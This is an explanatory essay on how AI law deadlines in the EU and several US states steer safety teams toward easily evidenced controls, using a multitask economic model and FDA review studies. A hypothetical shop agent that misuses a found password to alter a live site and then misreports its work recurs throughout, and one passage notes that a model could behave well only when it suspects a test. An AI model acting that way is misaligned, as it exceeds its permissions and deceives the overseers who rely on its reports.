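# How compliance deadlines shape which AI safety practices get built first

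## Which AI safety duties have dates, and what each one asks for

Since 2024 the European Union and several US states have passed AI laws, and most of the duties in them start on a fixed date. Some duties cover the largest AI models and the disasters they might cause, while others cover fairly ordinary software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies tend to plan backwards from these dates.

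Suppose a company has one safety team and a legal deadline six months away. By then it must publish a document on how it manages catastrophic risks, set up a way to report serious incidents to a state office, and file a statement that names, among other things, three people the office can contact. The company's AI systems also sometimes do things nobody told them to do, and nobody on the team is sure how to prevent it. What the team builds first depends partly on what the law requires by the deadline and on the consequences of missing it.

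### What counts as a deadline

A *compliance deadline* is the date from which a legal duty applies, or by which a company must do a specific act such as filing a form. It can be later than the date a law takes effect. California's rules on automated decisions, for example, took effect on 1 January 2026, after the California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted them on 24 July 2025 and another state office approved them on 22 September, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments*. But a business that uses software to make significant decisions about people has until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), so its engineers have until then to finish the work.

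Accounts differ on when the EU adopted its 2026 amendment to the AI Act because any of three dates could pass for "adoption". The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, where the member governments sit, followed on 29 June. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's database of law, gives 8 July as the date of signature. The amendment was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Companies did not need to have anything new ready on any of these five dates.

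Enforcement can also start later than the duty. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks, such as the ones behind chatbots) have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine the companies that provide them until a year later. In Colorado, the attorney general must normally send a notice of violation and give the company 60 days to fix the problem before suing. A company that is a few weeks late may therefore pay nothing, but the attorney general can skip the wait if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

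Many duties also come with further deadlines once they take effect. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to review their risk documents every year, publish any material change within 30 days, and send the state a summary of certain risk assessments every three months or on another agreed schedule.

### Who must do what, and when

Those three state laws apply to *frontier developers*, meaning companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any further training after the original run. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Their main duty is to publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Legally, a catastrophe is a single incident that contributes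 to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as help with a biological weapon.

The EU's AI Act applies to many more companies. It covers providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use those systems in their work. Its heaviest duties concern *high-risk systems*, which are used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Colorado's law similarly applies to developers and users of software that materially influences decisions on education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or government services. It excludes many kinds of software, including spell-checkers and spam filters.

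The dates below come from the legal texts where those texts set them. The European dates come from the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The state dates come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) and the California privacy agency. For California's other law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the duties come from the bill and the starting date from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

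| Date | Law | Who must comply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb 2025 | EU AI Act: bans | Anyone selling or using AI in the EU | No prohibited practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 Feb 2025 | EU AI Act: AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Measures that support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 Aug 2025 | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers of new models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; risk assessment for the most capable models |
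| 1 Jan 2026 | California SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | Framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
| 2 Aug 2026 | EU AI Act: transparency | Providers and deployers | Notice that a person is dealing with an AI, labels on deepfakes, machine-readable marks on synthetic content |
| 2 Dec 2026 | EU AI Act: marks from older systems | Providers of content generators on the market before 2 Aug 2026 | The same machine-readable marks |
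| 2 Dec 2026 | EU AI Act: new bans | Providers and deployers | Safeguards against sexual images made without consent and child abuse material |
| 1 Jan 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, filed disclosure statement |
| 1 Jan 2027 | Illinois SB 315, most duties | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | Model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, filed disclosure statement |
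| 1 Jan 2027 | Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of decision software | Documents for customers, notices to consumers, explanations within 30 days, human review |
| 1 Jan 2027 | California automated-decision rules | Businesses using such software for significant decisions | Ways for consumers to get information and opt out |
| 2 Aug 2027 | EU AI Act: older general-purpose models | Providers of models on the market before 2 Aug 2025 | The same documents as for new models |
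| 2 Dec 2027 | EU AI Act: high-risk systems in listed areas | Providers and deployers | Risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight, conformity assessment |
| 1 Jan 2028 | Illinois SB 315, remaining duties | Large frontier developers | Framework and yearly independent audit |
| 2 Aug 2028 | EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | Providers and deployers | Much the same as for listed areas |

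Four sets of duties begin on 1 January 2027, and a company that both trains frontier models and ranks job applicants with software could face all four. For model developers, the overlap between state laws reduces the work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised and together a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country. A developer that wrote a framework for California in 2025 has done most of the writing for New York, but it must also change how it handles incidents so that it can report them within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

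Illinois delays only its framework and audit requirements until 2028. The act's other duties take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the statute this way, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), which predates the governor's signature, also puts transparency reporting in 2028. As a result, during 2027 a large developer's model reports must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have one. California already requires a framework, so the gap probably matters little in practice.

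The EU's high-risk dates are less strict than the table suggests. The AI Act has a *legacy clause*, a rule that exempts systems already on the market before a deadline, usually until someone changes them significantly. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the date, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old conditions as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The EU also postponed both high-risk dates in 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. In the US, a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay Colorado's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

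Federal law had not overridden the state laws as of mid-2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois passed its act in July despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points to an executive order that challenges state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

### Documents, and things that have to work

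A *control* is a measure an organisation takes to limit a risk, such as a policy, a test, a log or a human check. For example, arranging servers so that only six engineers can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a control against theft. An *easily evidenced control* is one that a company can prove to an outsider it has, using a document, a record or a visible feature. Colorado's notice to consumers is a clear example. An employer can meet the duty with a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, telling people that software will play a part in the decision. Anyone can load the page and see whether the notice is there.

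Many of the duties in the table are of this kind, and several of the laws require evidence directly. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep, for three years, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation that demonstrates the system meets the rules. California's privacy agency, under the same package of rules as the automated-decision duties, requires businesses to submit an attestation that they completed their risk assessments. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer that fails to file its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 for each day the statement is late.

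All three frontier laws require a large developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it, so the duties go beyond paperwork. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation of its own commitments and up to $3 million for later ones. The weakness is that the developer writes the commitments. The laws list ten topics the framework must address, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, but leave the developer a great deal of room in what it promises under each.

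Some duties go further and depend on whether a safeguard works. The EU's new bans on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material apply to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate measures to prevent it reliably. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the recitals, these measures are adequate only if they demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A policy document isn't enough to meet that standard, so a provider has to build safeguards, try to get past them, and fix what gets through. A dated duty can therefore require engineering work, at least where lawmakers can name the bad output and a tester can try to produce it.

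The EU moved the other way on AI literacy. Companies originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development, and the EU added that they do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The EU made the change because companies had complained about the burden, which small firms felt most. The new duty is plainly easier to prove compliance with, and a list of completed courses would seem to meet much of it.

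### The harder problem

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions itself. For example, an agent asked why a shop's website is slow may read the code, run tests, edit files and install a fix without anyone approving each step. *Agent misbehaviour* is when an agent acts outside its instructions or permissions. An agent allowed to change only a test copy of the shop's site might find an employee's password in a file, use it to alter the live site, and then report that it changed only the copy.

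The shop could write a rule that agents must not use passwords they come across, and could show it to an inspector within a minute. But no document can establish whether the agent will follow the rule next month, on a task nobody has tried before. Limiting what the agent can reach would help, as would keeping a log that the agent cannot edit, and both are easy to show an inspector. However, if the agent needs broad access to do its job, the limits will have gaps, and someone still has to read the log and recognise a false report.

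Under the frontier laws, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. Developers must also report any *critical safety incident*, which the laws define to include certain kinds of deception by a model, to the state. A developer must have the description and a reporting channel by the deadline, but the laws don't specify how well its oversight of agents has to work.

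### Two hypotheses

There are two rival views of what the team in the opening example will do, and of whether it matters.

The first is *displacement*, meaning that effort moves away from one kind of work because another is rewarded or enforced more strongly. On this view, the team completes the framework, reporting channel and filing first because those have a deadline and a penalty. Work on agent misbehaviour has neither, so it waits, and when one deadline passes, another is already scheduled. If this is right, deadlines should leave hard safety work with fewer people or less money than it would otherwise have had. The effect should be strongest where compliance is easy to demonstrate and few staff can do both kinds of work.

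The second is *shared benefit*, where the deadline gets the team its budget. A company that must report an incident within 72 hours needs good logs, staff on call and somebody with the authority to investigate, all of which are also useful for catching a misbehaving agent. Deadlines can also create expertise outside the company. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* makes a similar point about Illinois, where the 2028 audit date gives people roughly a year and a half to build the auditing skills the law will need. If this view is right, hard safety work should grow alongside compliance work and draw on the same tools and people.

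The disagreement is largely about whether a company's safety budget is fixed. If it is, time spent on filings is taken from other work, and the question is which work. If a legal deadline can enlarge the budget, the question is whether what the company buys with the extra money is still useful after the inspection. Counting published frameworks or filed forms can't settle this, because both views predict many of them. The useful evidence is about safety work that had no legal deadline: how many people did it before and after the deadline for other work, and whether they used anything bought with the extra money.

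## How a deadline moves effort from one kind of work to another

A legal deadline affects a safety team through ordinary project planning, and work that no law requires can be dropped at several points in that process.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. The paper is about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but its account of how deadlines go wrong fits companies too. Anyone can see when an organisation misses a deadline, but if it meets the deadline by doing worse work, the harm may take years to appear and is hard to measure even then.

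A developer preparing for New York's law, which applies from 1 January 2027, starts with a *gap analysis*, a list of everything the law requires and what the company already has. Incident reporting is listed as a gap, because the process that satisfies California is too slow for New York. The list also includes the framework's passage on models that circumvent oversight, which is marked complete if the company has already written it. If one of the company's agents has misused a password, as the shop's agent did, the list doesn't include finding out why, because the law doesn't require it.

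The planners then schedule backwards from the date. The reporting process must work on 1 January, so staff should rehearse it in early December. That means the on-call rota must exist by mid-November, and someone has to pick the people in October. The password question is hard to schedule this way because nobody knows whether it will take a week or a year.

When the team then asks for money, it can tell the finance director what the reporting process will cost, when it will be finished and what the fine is for missing the deadline. On the password question, it can only guess about an accident that may never happen and, if it did, might hurt someone other than the company. The finance director can reasonably fund the reporting process first.

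Finally, when time runs short, managers rank the remaining tasks by what an inspector will ask for, so they put writing a logging policy ahead of improving the log itself. This can happen even if everyone involved acts in good faith and thinks the password question is important.

But the plan has also produced an on-call rota and a faster way to investigate incidents, and both might help the people studying the agent. Whether they gain or lose overall depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other. A small model can make this relationship precise.

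### A model with two kinds of work

The model comes from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, who wanted to know why employers so seldom pay strictly by results. Their leading example is a teacher. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may put more effort into the basic skills that the tests cover and less into curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. (In this literature the "agent" is the person doing the work. It has nothing to do with AI agents.)

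Let e1 be the effort a company puts into easily evidenced controls, and e2 its effort on safety work that is hard to evidence, such as finding out why an agent used that password. Each unit of effort brings a reward, a1 or a2. The reward a1 includes the fines the company avoids. The reward a2 includes the accidents it avoids and the satisfaction its staff take in solving the problem, so a2 can be well above zero even though no law sets it. The cost of the work is

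cost = ½ (e1² + e2² + 2g·e1·e2)

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, as it does when people work late or a manager has to bring in someone less suitable. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how doing more of one kind of work changes the cost of the other, raising it if g is positive and lowering it if g is negative.

The company chooses e1 and e2 to make a1·e1 + a2·e2 minus the cost as large as possible. It therefore increases each kind of effort until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more:

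a1 = e1 + g·e2

a2 = e2 + g·e1

The second equation gives e2 = a2 − g·e1. Putting that into the first gives a1 = e1 + g·a2 − g²·e1, and collecting the terms in e1 gives the solution. The same steps work for e2:

e1 = (a1 − g·a2) / (1 − g²)

e2 = (a2 − g·a1) / (1 − g²)

A compliance deadline raises the reward a1. The formula for e2 multiplies a1 by −g, so the sign of g determines whether hard safety work rises or falls. The table shows the effect when both rewards start at 1 and a new law raises a1 to 1.5.

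| Value of g | e1 before | e1 after | e2 before | e2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the tasks compete) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 (no connection) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 (the tasks help each other) | 1.33 | 1.87 | 1.33 | 1.47 |

When g is 0.5, effort on the hard work falls by half, although nobody has reduced the reward for it. Total effort still rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so the company could truthfully report that it is doing more safety work than before. When g is −0.25, the same law raises effort on the hard work by a tenth. The first case is displacement and the second is shared benefit, so the two hypotheses differ in the sign of g.

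The larger g is, the smaller the rise in a1 needed for the company to give up hard safety work altogether. When g is 0.5, this happens once a1 reaches 2. When g is 0.8, a rise in a1 from 1 to 1.25 is enough. When g is exactly 1, the two tasks draw on the same hours in the same way, and all the effort goes to whichever has the higher reward, however small the difference. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this extreme case for much of their paper.

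The law sets a required amount of work and fines companies that fall short, rather than rewarding each unit of work. The model also covers this case. If the law requires an amount m of easily evidenced work and the company does exactly that much, the amount of hard work is e2 = a2 − g·m. With g at 0.5 and m at 1.33, e2 is again 0.33. Unlike with a per-unit reward, the company has no legal reason to do more than m.

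Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strong the reward for the measurable task should be when the other task can't be measured at all. With this cost function, and a first task that the employer can measure perfectly, the best reward is a1 = B1 − g·B2, where B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of a little more of each kind of work. This holds only as long as people do some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. If both are worth 1 and g is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If the unmeasurable work is worth 2 instead, the best reward is zero. If both are worth 1 and g is −0.25, the best reward is 1.25, more than the measurable work itself is worth, because the reward also increases the unmeasured work.

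In their example, contracts to remodel a home rarely penalise the builder for finishing late, although delays are common and can be miserable for the owner. Commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality. A homeowner who fined the builder for every late day might get a kitchen that is finished on time but badly built.

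### What g stands for in a safety team

In a safety team, g is positive mainly because few engineers understand a frontier model well enough to describe its risks in a legal document, and those engineers are usually the ones who could investigate why its agents misbehave. Each afternoon they spend explaining the model to a lawyer makes their remaining time more valuable. Computing power can also make g positive, if the tests for a model report have to run on machines that the researchers wanted to use.

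When work done for a deadline helps other safety work instead of taking effort from it, the main reason is that it produces things more than one person can use. For example, a researcher studying stolen passwords can search a month of agent activity in a few minutes using the log that a developer built for its incident reports. Tests that the company wrote for one model report may also catch a new problem in the next model.

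A single law can both raise and lower g. Filing a form takes time and produces nothing a researcher can use, while keeping a log takes more time but produces a good deal that researchers can use. The mix of controls the law requires therefore affects the sign, and some controls are far easier to provide evidence for than others.

Timing also affects g. In the three months before the deadline, the engineers building the log aren't doing research, and g is positive. A year later, the log takes little work to maintain, and g may be negative. Comparing safety research just before and just after a deadline could show displacement where a longer comparison would show a benefit. The opposite mistake is possible if a company builds a good log for the deadline and then stops paying anyone to read it.

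### Urgency without a penalty

The company in the model responds to real rewards, but people also respond to deadlines when they have no good reason to. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which participants chose between an urgent task and one that paid more. The researchers designed the experiments to rule out sensible reasons for choosing the urgent task, such as it being easier or having a more certain payoff. Some participants still chose it and earned less.

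In one experiment described by the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, researchers offered 124 people a choice between two tasks that involved writing product reviews, one for three Hershey's Kisses and the other for five. Almost everyone chose five. The researchers then told another group that the three-Kiss task had to be finished within 10 minutes and the five-Kiss task within 24 hours, and 31% chose the lower reward. The marketing newsletter Why We Buy puts the share without time limits at about 13%, so the limits would have changed the choice of roughly 18 people in every hundred. Versions of the experiment with money gave similar results.

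The effect was stronger in people who felt busy, which probably describes most safety teams in the month before a legal deadline. Ercolano (2018) reports in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* that it was weaker when the researchers reminded participants of the payoffs at the moment of choosing. A company could easily do something similar by writing next to each task in the plan what would happen if nobody did it.

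Ercolano also describes a companion paper by Zhu and two other colleagues on distant deadlines. People who had longer to plan for retirement or organise a party judged the task to be harder and committed more time and money to it, although the length of time had nothing to do with the difficulty. The longer deadline could also lead them to put the task off or give up. The effect shrank when the task was well defined or the person had done it before. A compliance deadline two years away might therefore lead a company to budget generously for a vaguely worded duty. Whether that helps or harms other safety work depends on what the money buys.

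These are small choices by individuals, and a company has budgets and managers that might correct them. Even in the chocolate experiment, 69% of people with a time limit chose the better reward. The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *Deadlines make you productive, but what do they do to your motivation?* found that university students' motivation fell as exams approached but their studying did not, and the researchers suggest mere urgency as one of several possible explanations. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated, with adult participants, Ariely and Wertenbroch's experiment on whether deadlines help people overcome procrastination, and did not reproduce the original result. That experiment tested a different claim, but the failed replication is a reason not to rely heavily on a few laboratory studies. The urgency experiments make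 it plausible that a deadline influences people beyond the penalty for missing it, but they can't show how much of that influence remains inside a company.

### Drug reviews before a deadline

The FDA offers a better test because it has expert staff, a real penalty and a record of what happened afterwards. Before 1992 it had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. A law that year let it collect fees from drug companies in return for accepting targets for how quickly it would decide: six months for "priority" drugs, which treat conditions that lack a good therapy, and twelve months for the rest, shortened to ten after 1997. If it missed too many targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff. Speed was therefore easy to see and costly to miss, much like e1, while care in the review was harder to see, like e2, and the same reviewers had to supply both.

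Carpenter and colleagues looked at 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated the chance of approval in each month of review for drugs not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month target, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely in the sixth as in the eighth, after the target had passed. Priority drugs from before the targets show no such peak. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the target changed from twelve months to ten. That shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

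The yearly target may explain the drop after the deadline. Once a review was late, it no longer counted toward the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry it. A company that misses a deadline could treat the overdue work the same way, unless the fine grows with each day of delay, as New York's does for disclosure statements.

Whether the rush made decisions worse is much more contested. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported in 2008, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA could not reproduce the 2008 numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

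Carpenter published corrected figures that July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings and said the FDA's own records had also missed many. The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few reclassified warnings can change the ratio considerably. The two sides also seem to have counted "near the deadline" differently, since 88 of 314 drugs is far from a vast majority.

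The 2012 paper widened the comparison to drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. In a sample of 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with the rest. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the final stage of review, when the agency settles the label and plans how to manage the drug's risks.

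Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. (Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written to the journal about the 2008 study.) After cleaning the data and adding variables they thought plausible, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Confounding could arise because a drug with ambiguous trial results may take longer to review, which makes it more likely to reach the deadline undecided, and may also be riskier whatever the reviewers do in the last few weeks.

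Later work avoids part of this problem by looking at dates that are unrelated to any particular drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, without any formal quota to explain it. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The December surges account for about 20% of all approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), whereas an even spread over the year would put about 8% in the whole month. The time of year doesn't itself make a drug riskier, although companies might still time their applications in ways that affect the results.

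Strong evidence shows that deadlines change when decisions are made, and an FDA official critical of the 2008 study described the same crowding of decisions. The evidence that rushed decisions are worse is weaker. Most of it supports that conclusion, but the size of the effect under the FDA's own deadlines depends on whose data one trusts. Faster reviews also benefit patients, who get the drugs they need sooner. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

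### What the model leaves out

In the model, the company is a single decision-maker. In a real company, the general counsel worries about the fine and the head of research worries about the accident, so the balance between a1 and a2 may depend on which of them has more influence with the chief executive. A company can also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom extend their model to two workers and find that the employer should give the easiest tasks to monitor to one and the hardest to the other. It can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing the second away from tasks that are hard to monitor. An AI developer could do this by separating its compliance office from its safety researchers. The office would still need the researchers to explain how the models behave, so the split can't be complete, but it would bring g closer to zero.

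The rewards in the example are also fixed, but a law might change a2. A developer that must report certain deceptions by its models to the state has a new reason to prevent them. In the model, hard safety work stays at the same level if a2 rises by g times the rise in a1. With g at 0.5, an increase in a1 from 1 to 1.5 doesn't reduce that work as long as a2 rises to 1.25. But a2 could also fall if managers feel that publishing a framework has dealt with the subject. The reward a1 is also uncertain, because a company that expects lawmakers to postpone the deadline will give the fine less weight.

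Hiring is the model's most important omission for the argument between the two hypotheses. The cost function stays the same after the law arrives, as if the company couldn't add staff. Suppose instead that the company doubles its capacity, so that any given amount of work costs half as much. Both kinds of effort then double. With g at 0.5 and a1 at 1.5, hard safety work rises from 0.33 back to 0.67, its level before the law. Hiring can therefore undo displacement completely, but in this example the company has to double its capacity, and it ends up doing four times as much compliance work as before the law.

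A deadline can come with money for staff. The law that set the FDA's deadlines for reviewing new drugs also provided fees to help fund the reviews. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency expected to spend on reviewing new drugs that year. Its drug review centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth may have come before the fees. Carpenter and colleagues accounted for staff numbers in their estimates and still found that approvals clustered in the last weeks before the deadline.

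## What can be proved by a given date, and what cannot

In the multitask model, a deadline shifts effort toward work that a company can show it has done. How much the deadline threatens other safety work depends on how much of that work an outsider can check. Most of it is harder to check than a public notice, which anyone can check, but easier than an agent's future behaviour, which can't be checked.

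### Eight practices, from easiest to hardest to prove

The table ranks eight common practices by how easily an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, could verify them. The times are rough estimates for a company starting with little in place.

| Practice | What an outsider can see | Time to produce | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and named owners | A signed document and a name | Days to weeks | Whether staff follow the policy and the owner has any authority |
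| Inventory of AI systems | A list of systems and their uses | Weeks to months | Whether the list is complete |
| Training records | Who finished which course | Weeks | Whether anyone works differently afterwards |
| Published framework | A public document | A few months | Whether its limits are sensible, and whether the developer would keep to them at a cost |
| Logs | Time-stamped records of what a system did | Weeks to set up, then months to accumulate | Whether they record the right things and anyone reads them |
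| Capability tests | Scores, and a method others can repeat | Weeks per model, longer if the tests are new | Whether the model could do more with better prompts or tools |
| Tests of agent behaviour | Transcripts and failure rates from simulated tasks | Weeks per round, with no natural end | What the agent does in situations nobody simulated |
| Assurance that a model will not act against its developer | An argument built from tests, monitoring and study of the model's internals | Unknown | Whether the argument is right |

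The order of the first four is debatable, because each is easy to show but hard to judge. One example is a commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign to help show that they meet the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, and must describe this in their safety framework. An inspector can easily check for those four roles. But the provider must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and an inspector would need to know the company well to judge whether, for example, three engineers are enough.

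A company can't easily show that its inventory of AI systems is complete. It can list the systems it bought through its purchasing department, but that list won't include the free tool that one recruiter uses to summarise CVs. An auditor couldn't tell from the list that anything was missing.

A company can write a policy in the week before a deadline, but six months of logs take six months to collect. A team that plans backwards from an audit therefore has to turn logging on early, and it can use the records long before the auditor arrives.

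A capability test measures how well a model can do a task, such as giving correct advice on growing a dangerous virus, when someone is trying to get it to. Other people can repeat the test, so a high score is good evidence that the model has the ability. A low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better prompts might get more out of the same model.

Tests of agent behaviour measure what an agent does when nobody asks it to misbehave, and they need many runs. Suppose the shop's engineers leave a password in a file in 100 simulated repair jobs, and the agent never uses it. An agent that misused passwords in 3% of such jobs would still pass about one time in twenty, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 3%, which could still mean nearly 300 misused passwords over 10,000 real jobs. To rule out a rate of one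 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 clean runs. They could automate those runs, but the result would apply only to real jobs that resemble the simulated ones.

Running more tests doesn't settle whether a model would act against its developer, because a model that would do so if it could get away with it also has a reason to behave well whenever it might be in a test. Developers can look for signs of this inside the model and monitor what it does in use. But they have no accepted standard for when the combined evidence is good enough, so a project planner can't set a completion date for this work.

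A company can sometimes replace a claim it can't prove with one it can. For example, a shop can't prove that its AI agent would never choose to alter the live site, but it can cut the agent's network connection to the site and invite an auditor to try to get through.

### Why the first standard covers management

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Companies that follow one are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research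 Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The standards bodies, already behind schedule, then shortened their own checks. In October 2025 they decided that a draft could skip the final formal vote if it did well in the public enquiry, when national members and others comment. They would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

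The first standard to come out was EN 18286, on quality management systems, which are the procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control how it makes its products. Sources date it differently because it was published before it became applicable. The standards bodies had published the text by July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it became applicable, after the EU published its decision in the Official Journal. Companies could rely on it for a presumption of compliance only from that date.

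A provider of hiring software has until 2 December 2027 to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules. If it follows the standard EN 18286, authorities will presume that it meets Article 17, which requires a quality management system. But Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development, so the provider has to decide for itself what is sufficient there and defend the decision later. A cautious compliance manager would therefore probably start with the quality management system. Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow, because the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It points them to the code of practice, which gives no presumption of compliance.

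The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers testing, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, as well as roles, staff competence and documents. But "quality" in the draft means compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. A management standard can require a company to test its hiring software, but someone else has to decide how often the software may be wrong, and the standards that would help with that aren't finished.

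CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". This standard may have come first because compliance with it is easier to prove. Another possible reason is that a committee can agree more easily that a company must have a testing procedure than on what score it must reach.

But management standards have another advantage in that the committee could adapt older ones. ISO 9001, the general quality standard, dates from 1987. The draft of EN 18286 has annexes matching its clauses to ISO 9001 and to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, says companies can use the new standard to extend a quality system they already have.

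The history also partly counts against this explanation. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the AI Act, so the committee wrote a new standard. It approved the project only in October 2024, 17 months after the Commission's request. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) adds that the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies. Still, the committee could write new text on a familiar pattern, which is quicker than inventing a measure of robustness.

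Logging does not fit well with the idea that the practices easiest to prove come first. Logs are fairly easy to check, yet the European logging standard is also unfinished. Smith notes that the quality management draft overtook an international logging draft that had already reached consensus.

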